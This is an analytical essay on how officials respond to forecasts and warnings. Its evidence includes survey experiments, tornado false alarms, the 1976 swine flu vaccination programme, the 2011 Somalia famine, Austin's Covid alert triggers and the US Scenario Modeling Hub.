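Two sets of experiments with epidemic messages found that expressing certainty causes problems later. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in 2020. Playing down the uncertainty in Covid projections initially raised support for policies based on them. When participants learned that the projections had changed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell. They also found that criticism of the science from Democratic politicians lowered trust more than criticism from Republicans, so the damage from a failed forecast may depend partly on who points it out.

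Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, gave 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a new Covid vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One group's statement didn't mention uncertainty. The other three groups' statements did, either without a reason or with one of two reasons. Everyone then read that new data did show a link. Trust in the authority held up better among people who had been told of the uncertainty beforehand, and giving a reason did no apparent harm. Batteux and colleagues' vaccine study had much the same result.

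A forecaster who needs only one decision from a minister has a motive to sound sure. In an epidemic, though, forecasters nearly always have to advise the minister again, which gives them a motive to admit doubt.

### Recent misses count most

A forecaster who made her mistakes recently may have much less influence than one with the same average record whose mistakes are older. *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2024) showed this in an online experiment that paid American adults more the better they predicted inflation.

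McMahon and Rholes showed each participant three years of a central bank's past forecasts beside the actual figures, and asked for a prediction. The participant then saw the bank's new forecast and could revise her prediction. How far she moved towards the bank's forecast is the weight k in the updating rule. About 500 people each saw three of these histories, and the bank's average error was 0.83 percentage points in each.

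| Bank's errors over three years | Average weight on its new forecast |
|---|---|
| Large at first, then small | 64% |
| Steady | 59% |
| Small at first, then large | 11% |

Participants would have given the banks about the same weight if they had treated all three years equally, but they relied mostly on the latest year. McMahon and Rholes estimate that the latest year supplied about 98% of the average participant's judgement of a bank's accuracy when the bank had recently got worse, and about 68% when it had recently improved, so credibility was easier to lose than to regain.

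Banks lost less influence when their forecasts had always been poor than when they had recently got worse. In a separate test, a bank whose errors averaged 1.71 percentage points every year still got a weight of 47%. That was over four times the weight of the bank that had recently got worse, whose average error was half as large.

Giving recent errors extra weight can be sensible, because a forecaster's method may have stopped working, for example after a new virus or variant appears. But this does not easily explain why participants punished a decline so much more than they rewarded an equal improvement.

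The bank could repair some of the damage with a written message. Reinforcing the new forecast raised the weight people gave it, and saying that the bank had done better than other institutions raised it further. Admitting that others had done better cancelled the gain. It made no difference whether the bank blamed its errors on unforeseeable shocks or on its own policy mistakes. The same may be true for AI forecasters who keep revising their dates for advanced systems, since people will remember their latest revision.

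### Tornado warnings

People's responses to frequent tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period of the warning. That rate may be sensible, because half an hour in a cellar is a small inconvenience compared with a 25% chance of a tornado. But forecasters worry that the public will start to ignore the warnings.

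Older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no such effect. Two economists, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, then compared tornado casualties across the United States. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) summarises their finding that high false-alarm rates in a region raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29 to 40%. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, but could not observe this directly.

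Trainor and colleagues looked at behaviour more directly by asking people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet they did not perceive more false alarms than people elsewhere, and they disagreed about what a false alarm was.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached the opposite conclusion about behaviour in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter.

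In all of the studies, people had little idea of the false-alarm rate where they live. This makes the effect that Trainor and colleagues found harder to explain, because people can hardly lose faith in warnings over a rate they haven't noticed. They might have a vague sense that warnings come to nothing. Or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms that give people less reason to shelter. The southeastern surveys are puzzling too, because people were more likely to act if they thought warnings were more accurate, but also if they thought false alarms were more common. Perhaps those who pay attention to warnings notice both. The casualty figures are the most concrete evidence for a cry-wolf effect but also the least direct, so its size outside the laboratory remains uncertain.

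### From the public to officials

Nearly all the people in these studies were students or members of the public. One exception is McMahon and Rholes's check on the market for British government debt, where prices responded more to the Bank of England's communications when its recent forecasts had been accurate. Traders are professionals with a lot at stake, but they receive new forecasts every quarter and can look up every old one.

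Ministers may see one serious epidemic in a career, so each failed forecast carries more weight. They often remember the outcome but not what the forecaster claimed. Some officials, however, know the modellers and their earlier work. In Christen's survey, this familiarity was a common reason for confidence, so one failed forecast may matter less to these officials than to a newspaper reader.

The evidence on officials comes from case histories, which suggest that modellers usually keep their place in government after a failed forecast. Critics attacked the models behind the 2001 cull, but ministers facing swine flu in 2009 still, in Hine's words, "set a great deal of store by modelling". Officials told them at their first meeting on swine flu, on 27 April, that the data were too thin for modelling to be much use, but ministers regularly asked for forecasts anyway. Johnson's evidence suggests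 that a failed forecast can make the next warning harder to believe. Disbelief can have other causes too. Long before anyone ran epidemic models for ministers, governments had a false alarm to remember from 1976, when American officials rushed to vaccinate the country against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Hine wanted ministers to learn the limits of modelling when they took office and again when an emergency began. She also wanted SAGE to release its forecasts at regular intervals, so that no single set would be big news and the changes between them would show the public how uncertain the science was. Both ideas fit the experiments, though nobody has tested them on ministers. Ten years after she proposed them, the government announced England's second lockdown using a curve that its modellers had already replaced.

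## What do officials gain or lose by acting on a warning?

An official who trusts a forecast and understands its uncertainty can still have personal reasons to wait. The table shows what she can expect from acting early or from waiting, depending on whether the threat turns out to be real.

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| She acts early | The action prevents or limits the harm. Few people notice, and some call the action needless. | The action wastes money and may hurt people. Critics can find out who ordered it. |
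| She waits | Everyone can see the harm. Many officials share the blame, and some win thanks for the relief effort. | Nothing happens. Nobody thanks her or blames her. |

Early action that works can look like a mistake because it prevents the predicted harm, so people may accuse the official who acted of wasting money even if she saved lives.

The cost-loss rule compares costs and losses for the whole country. An official who cared only about her reputation would follow a similar rule, acting when the probability of the harm exceeded N / W. N is the blame she would get for acting with no visible benefit, and W is her share of the blame if she waits and the harm comes.

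In the invented outbreak, closing public venues would cost 1 billion and could prevent a loss of 20 billion, so it was worthwhile if the chance of that loss was above 5%. Suppose the minister would get 2 units of blame for a closure that seemed needless and 10 for overwhelmed hospitals. She would then want to close the venues only if the chance was above 20%, even though the country would benefit from closing them at anything above 5%. If five people shared the blame for the hospitals equally, she would get only 2 units, the same as for closing, so closing would never be in her interest. Nobody can measure blame this precisely, but it clearly matters whether one person or many would have to answer for waiting.

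*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) draws on interviews with 30 people who worked for aid donors, relief agencies and famine-warning services. Bailey found that donor officials worried most about paying for an early response to a famine that never came, because their superiors could easily trace the decision to them. "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line," one relief worker said. Waiting was safer for the officials because no donor could prevent a famine alone, so none felt responsible for one. Relief workers have an interest in blaming donors for delays, but Bailey found much the same reluctance to act early inside the relief agencies.

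### Do voters reward prevention?

Elected officials also have to think about voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how almost every American county voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training.

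When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief paid to local governments, for example to clear debris, did not. Voters may be more willing to reward a payment they receive than a service they share. Healy and Malhotra could not test whether voters would also reward preparedness money paid directly to them, because the government paid almost none that way.

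They then estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including later years, and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

Based on the standard error, each dollar spent on preparedness could save anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. The estimate is also an average for projects the government had chosen to fund, so the next project might save less. Even $1.60 is more than the dollar spent, yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party got more relief than others with similar damage, but no more preparedness money, which suggests that administrations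 saw political value only in relief.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters are not indifferent to prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Donald Trump's voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had, or had not, raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. Most people again put prevention first in a second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid.

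Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to a referendum, or 82%, compared with 75% of all such referendums. One more defeat would have put prevention below the average. In these votes, prevention was about as popular as other causes.

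The two studies can be reconciled because the survey told people exactly what each governor had spent, whereas few voters in a real election know which levees their government has repaired. Healy and Malhotra inferred from the votes that people do not want prevention, while Gilens and colleagues think people want it but seldom hear about it.

In 2006, 64% of California voters approved a measure to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had already warned about the state's levees, but the campaign reminded voters of Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans a year earlier. Healy and Malhotra think Katrina made the danger visible, but doubt that the effect lasts. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named them as their top concern, although part of that drop is because the later question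 was narrower.

Whether voters dislike prevention or never hear of it makes little practical difference to an official unless she is prepared to publicise it. Many legislators don't publicise it because they think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. That belief can deter them just as much if it is wrong. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, urges officials to spend more on prevention. He expects little backlash if the spending is not wasteful and both parties support it. Any spending can look wasteful after a false alarm, however.

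### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill and died. On 12 February the CDC found that he and three other recruits had caught a swine flu virus related to the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Further tests found 13 sick soldiers and suggested that up to 500 had been infected, but nobody found the virus spreading among people anywhere else.

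Joseph Califano, the health secretary, later asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to review what happened. For *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they interviewed most of the people involved and tried to get at least three accounts of each meeting.

On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. CDC staff could already see that they were in what one of them called "a no-win situation". If a pandemic came, people who couldn't get vaccinated in time would be angry, and if it didn't, the agency would have wasted public money.

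The CDC's director, David Sencer, nevertheless wrote a memo recommending that the government vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $134 million. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. In five days, officials had gone from describing a 2% to 20% chance of an outbreak to predicting a certain one as severe as the 1918 pandemic.

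The memo made it politically riskier for President Gerald Ford to refuse the programme. His aides thought the programme could do him no political good, but one of them called the memo "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if he refused. Mathews said later that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too low to spend money on. Waiting would normally have been the safer choice, but if a pandemic had followed, Ford alone would have been blamed, and the memo would have proved that he had been warned.

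Ford announced the programme on 24 March, 11 days after Sencer finished the memo. Congress funded it in April, but disputes over legal liability delayed the first vaccinations until 1 October. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because of evidence that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and no pandemic occurred.

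People in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco, though Neustadt and Fineberg point out that it vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign. Califano replaced Sencer in February 1977, but new administrations often replace senior officials. Nobody can say how much the programme hurt Ford politically. He lost the November election a month before it was suspended.

The decision to make the vaccine was easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and, if it spread, a 2% chance of being as deadly as in 1918. The chance of both is 0.04%, and 0.04% of a million deaths is 400. Spending $135 million to prevent 400 expected deaths comes to about $340,000 per death, in 1976 dollars. This calculation assumes a perfect vaccine with no side effects, but it also uses the lowest of the advisers' estimates.

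It was harder to justify giving the vaccine to everyone before the virus had reappeared. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine and wait, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had a medical reason not to wait, since a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity and flu could spread through a city in that time. They also had a political reason. John Seal, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health, recalled that either he or a colleague had warned Sencer what people would say if there were deaths: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice. Deciding separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it would have let the government change its mind when no new cases appeared, but would also have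 exposed officials to blame a second time.

### Somalia, 2011

In Somalia, forecasters gave better warnings of a more likely disaster, but governments waited to act. The table shows when donors received the warnings and when they paid.

| Date | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Famine forecasters begin warning of a crisis |
| February 2011 | They warn that poor rains from April to June could make it severe |
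| March 2011 | They warn specifically of famine |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions; donors have given $309 million to its 2011 appeal |
| 20 August 2011 | Donors have given $625 million |

Donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the previous seven months. Bailey says that tens of thousands of people, most of them children, had died by the time of the declaration.

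The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US government's aid agency, and a UN-run unit for Somalia produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) points to the quality and timeliness of the warnings, and argues that preventable food emergencies will continue until somebody has a reason to act early. FEWS NET was defending its own work, but Bailey, who did not work for it, agrees that accurate warnings were available.

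Oxfam and Save the Children complained in a statement, published by Scoop as *Failure To Respond To Early Signs Of Famine Cost Lives*, that some donors wanted proof before acting. Others had different priorities. Al Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled the areas where famine was coming, and American law threatened aid workers with up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States cut its aid. After famine was declared, the US partly relaxed its restrictions. Bailey infers that news coverage had made inaction worse for the US government than the risk of helping al Shabaab.

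Officials can even benefit from waiting. One of Bailey's interviewees recalled that after television covered an emergency, a minister's office asked for "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

The delay was poor value for money as well as deadly. Bailey cites estimates, made for the British government, of the cost of an emergency response to drought in the region and of an early one, which might include buying livestock before the animals weaken. In the Wajir district of Kenya, an early response would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia, the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If an early response removes the need for an emergency one, it is worth paying for under the cost-loss rule when the chance of a crisis is above 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia. Those thresholds leave out the lives saved.

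Donors responded to similar warnings about Ethiopia at different speeds. In 2000 they reacted slowly to a food crisis, partly out of frustration with Ethiopia's border war with Eritrea. In 2003 they sent more aid much sooner. Bailey's explanation is that Ethiopia had become an important ally against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and that earlier famines there had brought down governments. The end of the border war may also have made donors more willing to help, so the comparison does not show how much the alliance mattered. But a study Bailey cites, of American emergency aid from 1964 to 1995, found that whether a country was an ally affected the decision to help more than news coverage did.

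### Risks that nobody owns

Officials can also avoid blame for waiting if a risk is nobody's job. In the relief agencies that Bailey studied, local staff received the warnings and headquarters decided what to do, but it was often unclear who at headquarters was responsible. Some staff forwarded a warning by email and felt they had done their part. Some agencies kept no record of decisions, so nobody could later tell who had failed to decide.

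A government's list of risks can have the same effect, because departments have little reason to plan for a danger that isn't on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's confidential risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The paper's sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021. The 2026 public register gives the likelihood of a pandemic over five years, so the two-year limit may no longer apply to every risk.

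A minimum likelihood excludes unlikely events however bad they would be. Suppose one disaster has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing all 69 million people in Britain, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000. The first would kill an average of about 345 people a year and the second 100, but the rule would leave out the first. Planners have a reason for the limit, because nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 200,000 from one of 1 in 20,000. A short horizon is harder to defend, because many preparations take more than two years.

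Mengesha and colleagues think these rules leave out the kind of sudden crisis that advanced AI might cause. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure rather than an event that needs an emergency response. They found no body responsible for working out what departments would collectively need in an AI crisis, and they propose naming a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand. That would make it clearer who was to blame if the government failed to act.

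### What advisers leave unsaid

Advisers also have reputations to protect, and may limit their advice to what a minister will accept. Meyer noted that a politically unthinkable recommendation can damage a warner's credibility. An adviser who wants to be heard next time therefore has a reason to soften the advice now, and the minister may never learn what the adviser would otherwise have recommended.

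Advisers can also be reluctant to challenge a plan that a leader seems to have chosen. Before announcing the vaccination programme, Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected and offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody spoke. Several thought he had already decided, and one told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not saying that the government should wait for evidence of a real threat. Alexander, who had raised that issue two weeks earlier, wasn't invited. That evening CBS News reported that some public health officials thought the programme unwise but were afraid to say so publicly.

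It also matters who gives the warning. Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat warnings of war as attempts to persuade, so their success depends partly on what the listener thinks of the speaker. This fits the events of 1976, when Ford's staff distrusted Sencer and suspected him of exaggerating to get money. They trusted Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, and mostly stopped objecting once he backed the plan. But trust is not always enough, since in the case of Somalia the American government ignored warnings from forecasters it paid.

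### Why officials sometimes act early

Incentives are useful for explaining an official's decision only if we can predict beforehand whether she will be more afraid of blame for a disaster or for wasting money. Otherwise they can seem to explain any decision, since we can attribute acting to the first fear and waiting to the second.

These cases suggest that officials are more likely to act early when a particular person would have to answer for waiting. Ford would have been held responsible for a delay, whereas no single donor was in Somalia. Officials also seem more likely to act early when the people in danger matter to them politically, either as voters or as citizens of an allied country. It helps, too, if officials can picture the disaster. Cooper's father had told him terrible stories about 1918, and Mathews sent colleagues a new book about it. Finally, early action is easier if it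 serves another purpose. Several of Ford's advisers hoped that the programme would win support for vaccination in general, whereas aid to southern Somalia conflicted with American policy on terrorism.

So few cases cannot show which condition matters most, because all the conditions favoured action in 1976 and most were missing in Somalia. Researchers could test them by recording the conditions when a warning arrives, before anyone knows what officials will do.

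Some officials also act against their own interests. CDC staff thought the vaccination programme would only cause trouble for their agency, but recommended it because they believed in preventing disease. Ford went ahead with it even though his aides told him he could not win politically. He later said he would always "gamble on the side of caution". His own account may be self-serving, but Neustadt and Fineberg, who criticise much else about the programme, also concluded that he wanted to protect the public.

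Forecasters who want a decision can learn from Sencer's memo, which went to a named person with a deadline and a list of options. It was effective because it meant somebody would have to defend doing nothing. But it left out how unlikely most experts thought a pandemic was, and it gave Ford no later point at which to stop.

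## Which ways of presenting forecasts have changed decisions?

Sencer's memo got a decision from President Ford, but we can't tell from one memo which of its features mattered. The best evidence about formats is what officials did after receiving information in a particular format. Evidence about how a format affects officials' beliefs is weaker, because an official can change her mind and still do nothing. Evidence about which formats officials like is weaker still. The table sorts six formats on this basis.

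| Format | What the evidence records | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers agreed in advance | Alerts raised and money released | Decisions |
| Comparisons between options | Vaccine recommendations that drew on projections | Decisions, though it is mainly modellers who credit the projections |
| Findings tied to a ready-made action | Whether towns adopted the action, in a randomised experiment | Decisions |
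| Decision aids | How much officials thought programmes were worth | Judgements |
| Numbers instead of words | How credible people found an adviser | Judgements, by the public |
| Simple charts | Which charts officials said had helped | Preferences |

### Austin's alert system

A trigger is an observable threshold that officials agree in advance will set off a stated action, so they don't have to argue about when to act while infections are doubling. A trigger may also protect an official from blame for acting on a false alarm, because she can point to a rule that her colleagues accepted. If she does nothing after the threshold is passed, she has to explain why.

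Austin, Texas, built an alert system on this principle in the spring of 2020. Scientists, health officials, hospital managers and elected officials designed it together for a metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. It had five stages, and the choice of stage depended mainly on the seven-day average of new daily Covid hospital admissions.

The designers chose hospital admissions because they gave a reliable early signal. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that admissions in Austin closely tracked the number of intensive care patients six days later, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect). The highest correlation for case counts, which vary with the amount of testing, was 0.68.

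In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) explain how they used a model to choose the levels of hospital admissions that would trigger a change in restrictions. They simulated the epidemic under four levels of restriction. They estimated from the city's hospital data that the loosest level cut transmission by 51% and the strictest by 78%. They gave each day at the loosest level a penalty of 1, and each day at the next three levels a penalty of 10, 100 and 1,000. They then searched for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty across 300 simulated epidemics, accepting only those that kept intensive care within the city's 331 beds in at least 95% of the simulations.

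For the year from October 2020, the best rule was for the city to tighten restrictions when average daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120, and to relax them when admissions fell back below those numbers, after at least two weeks at each level.

The method still depends on value judgements. The tenfold steps imply that ten days without indoor dining are as bad as one day under a stay-at-home order. The 95% requirement allows a one in twenty chance that intensive care overflows. Somebody has to make these choices, as with the loss in the cost-loss rule, but here officials could see and argue about them beforehand.

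Yang and colleagues tested their thresholds on 300 new simulations alongside four other rules.

| Rule | Median days at the strictest level | Chance that intensive care overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's thresholds | 14 | 2.7% |
| Similar thresholds, but only two levels of restriction | 65 | 1.7% |
| Similar thresholds, set to protect hospital beds in general | 0 | 20% |
| French rule, based on the share of intensive care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
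| Harvard rule, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did badly because it waited for intensive care to fill, and by then many of the next patients had probably already caught the virus. Yang and colleagues tested all the rules in the model they had used to choose their own thresholds, so the comparison favours Austin. Even so, it shows that two reasonable-looking triggers can have very different consequences, which nobody could tell from the thresholds alone.

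In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because other patients had filled beds and they were short of staff. The modellers calculated that the strictest stages should start sooner. City officials delayed announcing the change until admissions began to rise, because they feared that revising the rules in a quiet period would damage public trust. On 23 December they moved to Stage 5, the strictest, in line with the revised thresholds. The number of Covid patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January.

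Yang and colleagues, who include the city's mayor and its health authority, credit the move with preventing an overflow, "but just barely". By March 2021 Travis County, which contains Austin, had recorded 73 Covid deaths per 100,000 people, against 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county around Houston. But these places differ in age, wealth and habits, which may explain part of the gap. Fox and colleagues also estimate that each infected person probably infected at least one other, on average, until 18 January, nearly four weeks into Stage 5. The trigger clearly changed when officials raised the alarm, but how much the alarm changed the epidemic is much less certain.

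### Money released by flood forecasts

Some aid agencies arrange in advance for money to be released when a forecast crosses a set threshold. Before the flood season, an agency writes down which forecast will trigger the money, what help it will give and who will pay, so it doesn't have to make a new appeal when that forecast comes. Somalia's donors had no such agreement in 2011. The Red Cross began testing this approach in the mid-2010s and set up an international fund for it in 2018.

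The UN's emergency fund agreed a two-step trigger for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Agencies would get ready when a flood was forecast about ten days ahead, and act when another forecast predicted it about five days ahead. The first warning came on 4 July 2020, and the fund released $5.2 million before the flood peaked. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of roughly 23,000 households.

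The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. Households that got the cash were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. This is good evidence that the cash helped, but weaker evidence that early cash helps more than the same cash a few weeks later, because the comparison group got no cash at all.

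Bangladesh is an unusually clear case of officials heeding a forecast, though. The records date the agreement first, then the forecast, then the release of money. Conditions there also suited a trigger. The Jamuna floods often enough for forecasters to check their methods against past floods, and a false alarm would have wasted little, because the money would still have gone in small sums to poor families.

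### Comparing options

Many decisions have no threshold to wait for. Officials choosing who gets a vaccine need to know how the results of each choice differ, and modellers can estimate that without predicting what will happen. The purpose of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub was to make such estimates. According to the Hub, it is hard to forecast a new infection more than three or four weeks ahead, even with the best models, but many decisions need projections months ahead.

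Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, describe how the Hub, which they helped to run, set its assumptions. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one factor with two about another. One factor was usually a choice open to officials, such as who would be offered a booster, and the other was outside their control, such as whether a new variant would escape people's immunity. Organisers, modellers and CDC staff settled the values in weekly calls, and between four and nine teams then ran the same scenarios through their own models. Teams could revise their results after discussing them together.

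The Hub combined the results in a way that preserved most of the disagreement between models, so the range widened when the teams differed. It also published each team's results separately, which let officials see whether a wide range came from one team's uncertainty or from disagreement among several.

Organisers tried to choose a low and a high value that the truth would fall between. In June 2021, for example, they assumed, based on surveys of vaccine hesitancy, that vaccination would level off at either 70% or 80% of those eligible. But as *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* explains, they had little information about how well vaccines worked against the new Delta variant or how quickly protection faded. The Hub warned that cases would rise again, but badly missed the timing and size of the Delta wave.

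*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds that the Hub had made public. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them outdated. While the assumptions roughly held, the Hub's 95% range for hospital admissions contained the true figure about 80% of the time, compared with 42% for a typical single model.

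The Hub was much worse at spotting turning points. Its projections of whether the epidemic would grow, shrink or stay flat were right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It anticipated only 24% of the increases, the changes hospitals most need to know about.

Comparisons between options can remain useful even when the projections are wrong. Suppose a model projects 200,000 hospital admissions if only people over 50 can have a booster, and 160,000 if all adults can. If the wave turns out half as large, the true figures might be 100,000 and 80,000. Both projections were twice too high, but the wider offer still prevents a fifth of admissions. It prevents only 20,000 admissions instead of 40,000, though, which matters if the programme is expensive. The comparison itself is unreliable if the model is wrong about how well the booster works.

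Loo and colleagues name two decisions that used the Hub's comparisons, both by the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In November 2021 the committee recommended vaccinating children aged five to 11, which the Hub had projected would prevent 7 to 9% of cases, hospital admissions and deaths across all ages by mid-March. In 2022 it recommended updated boosters for most people, not only those at high risk. The Hub had projected that boosters for all adults would cut hospital admissions by more than 20% and deaths by more than 15%, compared with boosters for people aged 50 and over. Loo and colleagues also say the projections supported the White House's push for manufacturers to deliver the new boosters in September 2022, two months early.

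The evidence cited for the 2022 decision is the official account by Rosenblum, Wallace and colleagues (2022), *Interim Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, which is better evidence than modellers' own impressions. But we cannot tell from it whether the committee would have decided otherwise without the Hub, because members also had evidence on the vaccines themselves. The Hub's projections at least compared the options the committee was considering.

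A later round compared three possible vaccine policies for 2024–25. *Scenario projections of COVID-19 burden in the US, 2024-2025*, by Loo, Jung and colleagues, reports that the epidemic diverged from the projections, but that the estimated benefit of vaccinating everyone persisted whether or not the models assumed the virus would escape immunity. This agreement is between model scenarios, so it does not confirm that vaccination had the estimated benefit.

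### Reminder letters in Brazil

The strongest evidence that information can change what a government does comes from Brazil and concerns taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments covering a total of 2,150 municipalities. In one, they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised payments. Mayors who came also received a printed summary.

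Between 15 and 24 months later, researchers asked municipal officials whether their towns sent such letters. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors, about 330, attended, so the gain across all invited towns was about 4 points, or about 33 more towns sending the letters.

The session did not encourage another common measure, financial rewards for paying on time, which suggests that it did more than remind mayors about tax collection. But Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that plain advice to send letters, with no research behind it, would have worked as well.

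Their other experiment measured the beliefs of 764 officials, mostly mayors, about how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. On average, officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results of a real trial, and then moved their estimates towards those results. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Unlike the policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied, these officials did not respond more strongly to good news than to bad.

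Reminder letters are a much easier case than a rare catastrophe, because the same doubt about a forecast can leave a mayor willing to send letters but stop a minister from paying to prevent a catastrophe. If letters cost a town $5,000 and trials suggest that they will bring in $50,000, a mayor who believes only a fifth of that estimate still expects $10,000 and should send them. Now suppose that a government could spend 1 billion to prevent a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening and would cost 100 billion. The expected saving is 2 billion, so the spending is worthwhile. But a minister who believes only a fifth of the forecast expects to save 0.4 billion and should refuse.

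Price is only part of the difference. Researchers had already tested the letters in several places, and a mayor can see whether the money arrives and stop sending them if it doesn't. Nobody can run a trial of measures against a catastrophe that comes once a century, and a minister who prevents one has no visible result to show for it.

### Helping officials judge size

Officials can have the right facts and still misjudge the importance of those facts. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government officials to value hypothetical programmes that differed in features such as how many people they reached and how long the benefits lasted. The officials placed a higher value on programmes with more impact, but their valuations rose far less than the impact did.

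Toma and Bell tested two decision aids. One showed programmes side by side, and the other calculated the yearly cost per person helped. Both made officials' valuations of programmes more sensitive to impact.

A hypothetical example shows why such aids might work. One programme costs $10 million and helps 2,000 people for a year. Another costs $12 million and helps 3,000 people for four years. An official who reads about them on different days might think them similar, since each costs about $10 million and helps a few thousand people. Calculating the cost per person per year gives $5,000 for the first and $1,000 for the second.

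A forecaster could do something similar for disaster preparations by estimating the cost per death they would be expected to prevent. Sencer's memo gave President Ford no such figure, and it is uncertain whether one would have helped him. The officials in the experiments were stating what programmes were worth, with no budget to spend or voters to face. The benefits of those programmes also did not depend on a disaster that might never happen.

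### Words or numbers

The cost-loss rule requires a numerical probability, but forecasters often use words instead. In an experiment with 601 American and Canadian adults, those who read that a share price was "unlikely" to rise substantially put the chance at 48% on average, although the researchers had expected something nearer 25%. Those who read "likely" put it at 63%. An official who should act when the risk passes 10% would learn very little from hearing that a disaster is unlikely.

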